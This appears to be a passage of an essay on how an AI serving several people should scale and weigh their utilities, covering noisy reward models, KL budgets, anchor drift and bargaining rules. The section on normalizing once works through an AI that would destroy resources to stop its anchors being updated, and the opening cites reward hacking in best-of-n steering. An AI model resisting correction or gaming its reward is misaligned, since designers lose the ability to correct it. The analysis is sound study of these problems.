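*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that control robots from images and instructions, and calls the benefit modest. The tests used 75 candidates and 60 test cases, each repeated ten times. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

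Hsu and colleagues vary the amount of caution from prompt to prompt, based on an estimate of how the candidates' scores are distributed near the top. If very high scores are rare, their method favours them strongly, as best-of-n does. If many candidates score near the maximum, it weights them more evenly. This worked better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. It is harder to use for setting anchors because it uses only the model's scores. Many high scores could mean that Ben is easy to please or that his model overrates many things, and the two cases need different anchors.

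### Asking the person to judge the result

Instead of relying on the model's rating, designers can show Ben the chosen policy and ask him to place it on his scale by comparing it with gambles between outcomes he knows well, as Ana did with the mixed garden. This is the closest equivalent to evaluating a medical policy on real patients. It measures the attained utility, which is 2.29 on average, so it has the same limitation as shrinkage, but it doesn't require anyone to know the noise ratio.

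Judging more than one policy improves the estimate considerably. If Ben accurately judges the 20 policies with the highest ratings, the best of them is worth about 3.1 to him on average, only 4 percent below his ideal point. The best of Ana's top 20 would be worth about 3.2 to her. The extra noise in Ben's model then matters much less, because the model only has to place a very good policy somewhere in the top 20.

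These judgments take effort because a policy for a language model covers many prompts. If Ben has to read 50 responses to judge each policy, he has to read 1,000 to judge 20 policies. His judgments may also be noisy. If they are, the highest of the 20 will again be too high on average, and he should judge the winner a second time. He also can't correct for policies the search never found, or for consequences he doesn't notice. If a policy only looks good, as the robotic hand only seemed to grasp the ball, his judgment will confirm the inflated rating. He can also exaggerate if he knows that his answer will set his scale.

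### Choosing a KL budget for each person

A KL budget limits inflation from the start. Aouad and colleagues use their ceiling on real improvement to show that the budget should grow like log(pM), where M is again the number of comparisons and p is the probability that a response suits a given prompt. Slower growth leaves available improvements unused, and faster growth risks overoptimization.

Suppose p is 0.01, Ana has made 200,000 comparisons and Ben has made 2,000. True utilities have a standard deviation of 1 for both people. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in Ana's model and 1 in Ben's, assuming that a hundred times as much data makes errors a tenth as large. If everything is normally distributed, the anchors follow from the earlier formula, in which the highest average rating within a budget K is the ratings' standard deviation times √(2K).

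| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of log(pM) | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Best true utility within that budget | 3.90 | 2.45 |
| Recorded anchor with separate budgets | 3.92 | 3.46 |
| Recorded anchor if both have a budget of 7.6 | 3.92 | 5.51 |

Ben's anchor is 12 percent below Ana's with separate budgets and 41 percent above it with a common budget, although the AI could achieve equally good outcomes for both. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would favour Ana in the first case and Ben in the second, while relative utilitarianism would favour Ben in the first and Ana in the second, so having less data doesn't always put a person at a disadvantage. A budget of about 3.8 for Ben would make the two anchors equal, but designers could find that number only if they knew how noisy his model was, and then they could correct the rating directly.

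Correcting for noise removes the unfairness under a common budget, where both anchors become 3.90, but worsens it under separate budgets, where they become 3.90 and 2.45. The rule was meant for choosing a policy that the AI will carry out, where it makes sense to move less far for someone whose preferences are uncertain. When the rule is used to set scales, Ben is treated as having less to gain because less is known about him. However, a common budget means a longer search for Ben, which is more likely to reach the rare errors that noise corrections miss.

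The separate budgets are also sensitive to p, which the experiments did not measure. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the budgets would be 5.3 and 0.7, and Ana's corrected anchor would be 2.8 times Ben's instead of 1.6. Aouad and colleagues' guarantee that gains keep growing with the budget holds only up to log(p√(2M)), which is 1.8 for Ana when p is 0.01. The theory therefore leaves a wide range even for someone with a lot of data.

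Any budget, common or separate, makes the anchor depend on the starting policy. Suppose Ana and Ben each have one favourite kind of answer, worth 1, and value all others at 0. The starting policy gives Ana's favourite one time in 10 and Ben's one time in 10,000. Always giving Ana her favourite requires a KL divergence of 2.3 from the starting policy, and always giving Ben his requires 9.2. With a common budget of 5, Ana's anchor is 1, but Ben can get his favourite only about 62 percent of the time, so his anchor is 0.62 even with perfect knowledge of his preferences.

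A search without an explicit budget can have the same problem if it samples from the starting policy. Hsu and colleagues derive a regret bound with a term for coverage, which measures how much probability the starting policy gives to the best responses. If that probability is tiny, no rule for selecting among a few thousand draws is likely to help. Companies usually train the starting policy to suit most users, so people with common tastes will tend to have higher anchors under any budget.

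### Estimating the compromise when the ideal point is uncertain

The remedies so far end with one number per person, which the AI then uses as if it were certain. Bayesian optimization keeps the uncertainty until the compromise is chosen. Binois and colleagues developed such a method for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in engineering problems, where each "player" is a design goal and each evaluation is expensive. It works as follows:

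1. Fit a Gaussian process to each goal. This is a model that gives every option an expected value and a measure of uncertainty, and describes how the values of different options are related.
2. Use these models to simulate many complete sets of values that are consistent with the evaluations so far.
3. In each simulation, find the ideal point, the disagreement point and the resulting compromise.
4. Measure how much the compromise varies across simulations, and evaluate next the option expected to reduce this variation most.

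Averaging the maximum across simulations, instead of taking the maximum of the average ratings, is another way to estimate an ideal point. Ben's highest average rating is 2.29, but each simulation adds plausible variation around the averages, and some policy usually turns out better than expected. If the assumed spreads are right, the simulated maxima average 3.24 over repeated cases, for both Ana and Ben. With very little data, a person's estimate would approach what the designers assume about a typical person, which seems fairer than an anchor that rises or falls with the amount of data. The estimate still depends on those assumptions, and a simulation based on normal errors would not reproduce Carla's overrated policies.

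The fourth step directs effort to the errors that could change the compromise. The method needs to search for Ben's favourite policy if a small change in his ideal point would switch the choice from vegetables to flowers, but not if the compromise would be the same whether that point is 3 or 4.

Binois and colleagues tested the method on two artificial problems, with four and six goals, for which they could calculate the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. With 70 and 90 evaluations, the method came substantially closer to that solution than a simpler procedure that searched in turn for the ideal point, the disagreement point and the compromise. It also did better than random sampling and a standard method for mapping efficient options. A few runs found the exact solution.

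The two realistic tests were harder to interpret because nobody knew the true ideal points. In the first, the method tuned a neural network for eight goals, including accuracy and training time. The smallest share of the ideal gain across these goals improved by only about 1 percent after the initial evaluations, because the disagreement point was so poor for every goal that most designs already achieved nearly their full ideal gain. In the second, the method adjusted 13 settings of a simulated building to match nine measurements, and it improved substantially on the initial designs.

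In both tests, the method set the zero of each scale at the nadir, the worst value a goal takes among efficient options. In the building test, uncertainty was highest when the method had to learn the whole nadir and lowest when engineers had specified part of it in advance, which suggests that the bottom of the scale was harder to learn than the top. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* describes a substitute for the nadir, the worst result each player gets under any player's favourite option. This needs no further search once every ideal point is known, but it can be too high or too low. It would also make Ana's zero depend on the search for Ben's favourite policy, so an error in that search could distort her scale as well as his.

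These problems are much simpler than serving people with a language model. Engineers can measure training time directly, whereas an AI has to infer Ben's utility from comparisons. The method also slows down as it simulates more options. With six goals, its more precise setting took almost nine minutes to choose each new evaluation, while a coarser one took 33 seconds and usually did nearly as well. The method could plausibly help two neighbours plan a garden, but an AI with millions of users would have to group them or simulate only a sample of them.

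## What happens to people's anchors when the AI can do more

Suppose an AI knew everyone's utilities perfectly and always found the best policy. Every recorded ideal point would then be correct, but it could still change whenever the AI learned to do something new, as Ana's did when the AI learned to build a greenhouse. This kind of change is anchor drift. People's preferences stay the same and only the feasible set changes. It differs from the growth caused by searching harder with a flawed model, because here the AI really can do more for people.

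### Dividing 10 units, then 1,000

Suppose the AI has R units of some resource to divide between Ana and Ben. Ana's utility equals the number of units she gets. Ben's utility from x units is ln(1 + x), so his first unit adds 0.69 and his eleventh only 0.09. Both get 0 if they fail to agree. Ana's ideal point is R, and Ben's is ln(1 + R). When R rises from 10 to 1,000, Ana's ideal point grows a hundredfold, while Ben's less than triples, from 2.40 to 6.91.

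Write a for Ana's anchor and b for Ben's. Relative utilitarianism maximizes

(R − x)/a + ln(1 + x)/b.

Moving a little more of the resource from Ana to Ben lowers her outcome by 1/a per unit on her scale and raises his by 1/(b × (1 + x)) on his. The loss and gain are equal when 1 + x = a/b. With the old anchors, a/b is 10/2.40 = 4.17, so Ben gets about 3 units. With the new ones, it is 1,000/6.91 = 144.7, so he gets about 144.

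The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule equalizes the two shares:

(R − x)/a = ln(1 + x)/b.

This equation has no simple algebraic solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

| Anchors set for | Units available | Ben's units, relative utilitarianism | Ben's units, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 units | 1,000 | 3.2 | 971 |
| 1,000 units | 1,000 | 144 | 219 |
| 1,000 units | 10 | 10 | 0.07 |

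With the old anchors, relative utilitarianism gives all the growth to Ana, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives most of it to Ben. The condition for relative utilitarianism, 1 + x = a/b, doesn't contain R, so Ben's allocation stays at 3.2 units however much the AI has. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Ben's utility must rise by 2.40 whenever Ana's rises by 10. Each such rise multiplies 1 + x by 11, so Ben needs 10 units to match Ana's first 10, 120 to match her first 20, and 971 to match her 29.

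New anchors moderate both results. Ana's scale grows much more than Ben's, so under relative utilitarianism each unit she gets counts for less. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, she has a much stronger claim, because her 29 units were nearly three times her old best but are only 3 percent of her new best.

Growth doesn't always cause this problem. In operations research, an ideal point that moves with the options has been called a displaced ideal since Zeleny (1974) proposed a method based on it in *A concept of compromise solutions and the method of the displaced ideal*. Zeleny (2005), in *The Evolution of Optimality*, gives an example with three goals and a budget of 4,658.75. Reaching the best value of all three goals at once would cost 6,616.56, so Zeleny scales that plan down by the ratio of the two budgets, leaving each goal at 70.4 percent of its ideal. This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky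 solution with zero as the disagreement point. Because the problem is linear, doubling the budget would double all three ideals and leave the compromise at 70.4 percent. Like inflation, anchor drift changes a compromise under the two rules based on shares only when it affects some people's ideal gains proportionally more than others'.

### Whose capability sets the scale

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI, raised this problem in the comments on Armstrong's post *Synthesising divergent preferences*. Armstrong combines one person's conflicting views on population ethics there, such as concerns for total welfare and for equality. He puts the views on the min-max scale, but concedes that the scale has no particularly nice properties.

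Dai asked whether the "best policy" at the top of this scale meant the best a human could realistically carry out or the best an agent of unlimited ability could. Armstrong first answered that either would work. Dai replied that the two give very different scales. Under a view that values total pleasure, an unlimited agent could take over the universe and use all of it to produce pleasure, while a person with an equal share among 8 billion people would achieve only one eight-billionth as much. Under a view with strongly diminishing returns, unlimited power might be only 2 or 100 times as good as a realistic share.

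Suppose a realistic share is 10 units and the whole is 80 billion. If ideal points are based on the whole instead of a realistic share, Ana's grows by a factor of 8 billion and Ben's by a factor of about 10, from 2.40 to 25.1. An AI that had all 80 billion units and followed relative utilitarianism would give Ben 3.2 units using the realistic ideal points and 3.2 billion using the unlimited ones.

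Armstrong withdrew the first answer and chose the realistic version, which compares the best and the worst that the person could do by each view's standards. Dai then asked why an AI should get different values from two people who are identical except that one is more capable. Armstrong replied that the scale is meant to measure how much a view gains when the person switches from opposing it to promoting it. The measure includes all the consequences of that switch, which are huge if the person is about to program a powerful AI.

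This reply explains what the scale measures but doesn't fully answer the objection when the scale is used to compare people. If Ana's anchor depended on what she could achieve by herself, making her more powerful would change how much the AI did for her. Taking everyone's maximum over the AI's policies avoids this because all the scales then depend on the same capabilities, though the scales still change when those capabilities do.

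### Normalizing once and regretting it

Dai also asked whether to repeat the normalization as people learn more about the world. Armstrong answered that the process is "completely time-inconsistent", so one should do it only once, at a specific time. Dai objected that people would almost certainly regret this, which strongly suggests that something is wrong with the idea.

Suppose an AI follows relative utilitarianism with anchors set for 10 units and foresees having 1,000. By its current scale, giving Ana 997 units and Ben 3 is worth 100.3. If its anchors are later updated, it will give Ana 856 and Ben 144, which is worth only 87.7 by the current scale. The AI would therefore rather destroy up to about 126 of the 1,000 units than let anyone update the anchors. Designers who plan to update such an AI's anchors would have to make sure that it doesn't try to prevent them.

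Armstrong replied that any normalization based on differences in future expected value has this feature. Suppose a utility u will become either 0 or 1 within the next day and can then change by no more than one ten-billionth. Another utility, v, becomes 1 if the person performs the same action every day for ten years, and is 0 otherwise. Today both have a range of 1. In two days, v still has a range of 1 if the person has kept up the routine, but u has a range of at most one ten-billionth. Normalizing again would make a unit of u count ten billion times as much as before, so the tiny remaining difference in u would count as much as whether the person completes the ten years.

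The example is a better argument against normalizing repeatedly than for normalizing on any particular date. Armstrong considered an idealized past date, before the person knew which options would arise, but noted that this still means picking a time. Armstrong also pointed out that the regret is unusual because it is between weights on preferences that one person holds. But with Ana and Ben, the regret belongs to different people, and one of them can object that the date favoured the other.

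### When nobody knows how much there will be

Dai described a related puzzle in 2014, in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* Tom wants to maximize total welfare over all time, while Eve cares mainly about herself and the near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support about 10^120 computing operations or an incomparably larger number. Both gain if they agree that Tom will give Eve his $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom accepts the smaller amount because resources matter so much more to him in the large universe.

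Someone unsure which of these outlooks is right could treat them as delegates in a "moral parliament", a model proposed by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Delegates who care about vast future populations would then have sold their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Dai says the best current estimate is that our universe is one of the small ones, so those delegates would have almost no influence now. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restates the argument that it would be rational to act as if such a deal had happened, but accepts that a supporter of total welfare may not be persuaded.

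In the comments on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Dai asked Armstrong how normalization could handle people setting their scales while the size of the universe is uncertain. Nearly all their effort will go to total welfare if they then find that the universe is large, and almost none if they find that it is small. Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size.

Suppose Ana and Ben think the AI is equally likely to have 10 or 1,000 units. A single scale set in advance uses their expected maxima, 505 for Ana and 4.65 for Ben. Relative utilitarianism then gives the following results.

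| | If there are 10 units: Ana, Ben | If there are 1,000 units: Ana, Ben | Expected utility: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scale set in advance | 0, 10 | 892, 108 | 446, 3.54 |
| Separate scale for each size | 6.8, 3.2 | 856, 144 | 432, 3.20 |

With the single scale, each unit Ana gets counts for 1/505. Even after Ben has 10 units, another would count for about ten times as much if he got it, so he gets all the units if there are only 10. If there are 1,000, Ana gets an extra 36 to compensate. Before they learn the total, both prefer this plan to separate scales. It is in effect the deal between Tom and Eve, and it leaves Ana with nothing in the half of cases where there are only 10 units.

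Armstrong recognized a drawback of separate normalization: the expected value of the separately scaled utilities no longer matches the original utility function. Ana values a unit equally whatever the total. On separate scales, her unit counts for 1/10 if there are 10 units and 1/1,000 if there are 1,000, so the AI misses a trade that both people want. Dai makes the same point about moral theories in the comments on the 2014 puzzle. Someone who forbids trades between theories will sometimes choose an option that some theories rank below an alternative and none rank above it.

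Another commenter doubted that the deal was needed, arguing that a philanthropist who divides money between short-term and long-term causes would give more to long-term ones on learning that the universe is large, because the opportunities are better. Separate scales do produce such a shift: Ana's share rises from 68 to 86 percent as the total goes from 10 to 1,000. But with the single scale her share rises from 0 to 89 percent, and the deal accounts for the difference.

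A single scale is also very sensitive to unlikely possibilities. If the chance of having 1,000 units is only 1 percent, Ana's expected maximum is 19.9 and Ben's is 2.44. Ben then gets 7.1 units instead of 3.2 in the likely case of 10 units. With the universe sizes in Dai's puzzle, a far smaller probability of the large universe would leave Ana with nothing in the small one.

### What the three responses do to the garden

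Designers can re-anchor whenever the AI's abilities change, keep the anchors from one date, or use a reference set. In the original garden example, flowers are Ben's favourite, and vegetables are Ana's until the AI can build her the greenhouse. Relative utilitarianism gives a different history under each of the three anchoring methods.

| | Before the AI can build a greenhouse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
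| Re-anchor | vegetables | flowers |
| Keep the first anchors | vegetables | greenhouse |
| Use a reference set that includes the greenhouse | flowers | flowers |

Re-anchoring makes the AI switch between two gardens that were available all along. If the greenhouse supplier closed every winter and reopened every spring, the AI would replant the garden twice a year, and Ana and Ben would pay for the work each time. The other two responses avoid this because they use a fixed ranking of gardens, so the AI switches only if a better-ranked garden becomes available or the current one becomes unavailable.

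Even if the AI keeps the first anchors, though, it abandons the old compromise. The greenhouse is worth 1.6 on Ana's old scale, more than the vegetables' total of 1.4 for both people, so the AI builds it and Ben's utility falls from 8 to 0. Using the reference set gives a stable answer, but the AI then plants flowers from the start because of a greenhouse that nobody can build yet.

A rule that lets new abilities affect the scales only if the AI will use them is circular. Under this rule, Ana's scale would ignore the greenhouse, because the AI doesn't build it after re-anchoring. But the AI needs the scales to choose a garden, and it doesn't know which abilities it will use until it has chosen. If the AI were certain to plant flowers and counted only that outcome, there would be no range from which to calculate anyone's scale, and any choice could be justified in the same way.

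### Consistency over time

The corresponding requirement in bargaining theory is the step-by-step axiom, which concerns negotiations in stages. Suppose a group first reaches a compromise on a small set of options and later gains more options. It can negotiate about the larger set from scratch, or treat the first compromise as the new disagreement point and negotiate only about further improvements. The axiom requires both routes to lead to the same result. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) used it to characterize the rules that always divide gains in utility in the same fixed proportions.

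Re-anchoring violates the axiom. If Ana and Ben divide all 1,000 units at once under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Ben gets 219. If they divide 10 first and then use the new anchors to share the gains from the other 990, he gets about 253. Under relative utilitarianism, dividing in two stages raises his share from 144 to about 180. Ben should therefore ask for an early settlement and another negotiation later, while Ana should insist on waiting.

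Keeping the anchors from the 10-unit stage turns the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule into one of Kalai's proportional rules. Ana gains 10 units of utility for every 2.40 that Ben gains, and he ends up with 971 units by either route. Neither of them can lose when the AI gains new options, provided it can always find an efficient compromise in these proportions. But the axiom doesn't determine the proportions, so someone has to set them, and they amount to a permanent comparison between Ana's utility and Ben's.

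*Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* reaches a similar result with a modified version of the axiom. The only rule that satisfies this version and several classical conditions is the one that maximizes the sum of utilities among compromises that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. Weakening one of those conditions allows only one more rule, the egalitarian one. One rule adds utilities directly and the other equates them, so both also need a scale that stays the same between stages.

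Consistency is harder if people discount the future at different rates. Suppose Ana discounts each year by 1 percent and Ben by 10 percent, and the AI gives them equal weight today. Its plan then counts what happens in year 20 nearly seven times as much for Ana as for Ben, because 0.99^20 is 0.82 and 0.9^20 is 0.12. If the AI resets their weights to equality in year 20, it will abandon that plan, even if its abilities haven't changed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves more generally that, under plausible axioms, if each objective may have its own discount rate, no combined reward can depend only on the current state and action. The AI has to take history into account, as it does when it keeps the anchors from an earlier date.

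An AI could also choose one policy for every future it might face, including futures in which it can do more. A commenter on Dai's 2014 puzzle compared this with holding a new moral parliament before every action. Separate decisions miss trades between times, so some other method would be better by every theory's standards. A single decision for all time captures those trades, but it is harder to apply and can't easily accommodate learning more about ethics. The commenter guessed that the single decision was still better, with branches for every way someone's moral views might change. For an AI serving many people, those branches would also have to cover changes in what it knows about their preferences.

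### Who gains from choosing the date

If designers fix the anchors once, each person can work out which date to ask for. If the AI will eventually have 1,000 units, relative utilitarianism gives Ana 997 of them with anchors from the 10-unit stage and 856 with anchors from the 1,000-unit stage, so she wants an early date and Ben wants a late one. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, she gets 29 units with the early date and 781 with the late one, so their preferences are reversed. This gives an advantage to whoever understands the rule and can forecast the AI's abilities, which in practice is probably the company developing the AI.

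Re-anchoring removes the choice of date, but developers still control what the AI learns next. Zeleny argues that people often design their set of options instead of taking it as given. In one example, spending the same $2,600 budget on a different mix of resources raises the highest attainable value of a goal from 2,375 to 2,938. Developers similarly decide which skills to train and which tools to provide. Under relative utilitarianism, a developer who prefers flowers could teach the AI to build greenhouses, knowing that it would never build one.

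On a min-max scale, even a purely harmful ability can have this effect. Suppose the AI learns to spread a weedkiller that would be worth −10 to Ana and −1 to Ben. Ana's scale now runs from −10 to 10 and Ben's from −1 to 20. Each unit of her utility counts half as much as before, while his counts almost the same, so the AI switches from vegetables to flowers. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that 0-to-1 scaling over all alternatives is sensitive to adding or deleting dominated ones, which are worse for everyone than some other option. Its own measure scales utilities over only the efficient options, known as the Pareto frontier.

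Scaling over the frontier would make the weedkiller irrelevant, but not the greenhouse, which is efficient because it is Ana's favourite. Another drawback is that, with only two people, Ana's favourite efficient option is always Ben's least favourite efficient option, and vice versa. Each person's favourite therefore has a total score of exactly 1, so vegetables and flowers would tie.

With a reference set, no one has a reason to steer the AI's training in order to change the scales, but people do have a reason to influence which options are on the list. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner could handpick the set. This warning is especially relevant here because they define possible options as those that are conceivable, even if they aren't currently feasible. What people can conceive of an AI doing changes over the years, and each revision of the list would reset the anchors as of a new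 date.

### People whose wants are easily met

Ben's wants become easier to satisfy as the AI's resources grow, but more resources always help him a little. Carla, by contrast, values each of her first two units at 1 and has no use for any more. Her ideal point stays at 2 as the AI's resources rise from 10 to 1,000, so all the drift comes from the person she shares with.

If Carla shares with Ana, relative utilitarianism gives Carla both of the units she wants, whether designers re-anchor or keep either set of anchors. This is because each unit is worth half of Carla's scale and at most a tenth of Ana's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives Carla 1.67 units when there are 10 to share and, after re-anchoring, 1.996 when there are 1,000. Growth therefore poses little risk under either rule to someone whose wants are modest and strictly limited.

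A generous reference set can harm Carla before the AI's resources grow. Suppose the set is based on 1,000 units while the AI still has 10. Ana can then reach at most 1 percent of her reference maximum, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule limits Carla to about 1 percent of hers, which is 0.02 units. Giving Carla another 1.98 units would satisfy her completely and lower Ana from 1 to 0.8 percent of her reference maximum. Carla does well under relative utilitarianism with the same reference set, but if Ana shares with Ben instead, he gets all 10 units and she gets none.

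When the AI has more resources than it had when the anchors were set, relative utilitarianism favours people whose wants are hard to exhaust. Ben's 3.2 units give him only 21 percent of the utility he could get from all 1,000, while Ana gets 99.7 percent of hers. Ana can argue that only she still benefits fully from every additional unit. Ben can answer that the scale was chosen when 10 units were the most anyone could have, and that nobody then meant it to justify giving her a hundred times as much. Their choices don't reveal how much Ana's utility matters compared with Ben's, so learning more about their preferences can't settle the disagreement.

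### Keeping the question open

Dai recommended keeping options open instead of committing to a process, in the hope that people will eventually work out what their values really are. Normalizing once could then be a second-best choice if time or competition forced a decision, and Dai thought Armstrong should say so clearly. Armstrong doubted that there are any true values to find. In Armstrong's view, the same human behaviour and thoughts imply different values under different assumptions, and people can choose among those assumptions only by using contradictory and incomplete preferences.

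The AI can hand out some resources before designers resolve that disagreement. When its resources rise to 1,000 units, relative utilitarianism gives Ana at least 856 and Ben at least 3.2 with either set of anchors. The AI can hand out those 859 units immediately and hold back the disputed 141. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the undisputed amounts are only 29 units for Ana and 219 for Ben, so the AI would have to hold back much more, 752 units.

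Armstrong also mentioned a way to set the weights that doesn't depend on the best attainable policy. It turns each view into concrete examples and measures how strongly the person approves or disapproves of them. But people's feelings respond weakly to scale, so a disaster a thousand times larger may not feel much worse. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* develops a similar idea, in which the AI copies how a person actually trades off preferences in situations where some are more fulfilled than others. These exchange rates can change with circumstances without the AI having to recalculate any maximum. However, a much more capable AI would put the person in situations far from any they have known, and it would have to predict their trade-offs there. The method also relies on one person holding all the preferences involved, so it doesn't extend to weighing Ana's utility against Ben's.

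Waiting for a better method also affects the outcome. In Armstrong's example, the chance to influence u disappears within a day, while v needs ten years of the same action. An AI that postponed every decision until people agreed on a scale would lose the chance to influence u and might interrupt the action v needs, so even a temporary arrangement has to give some weight to both.
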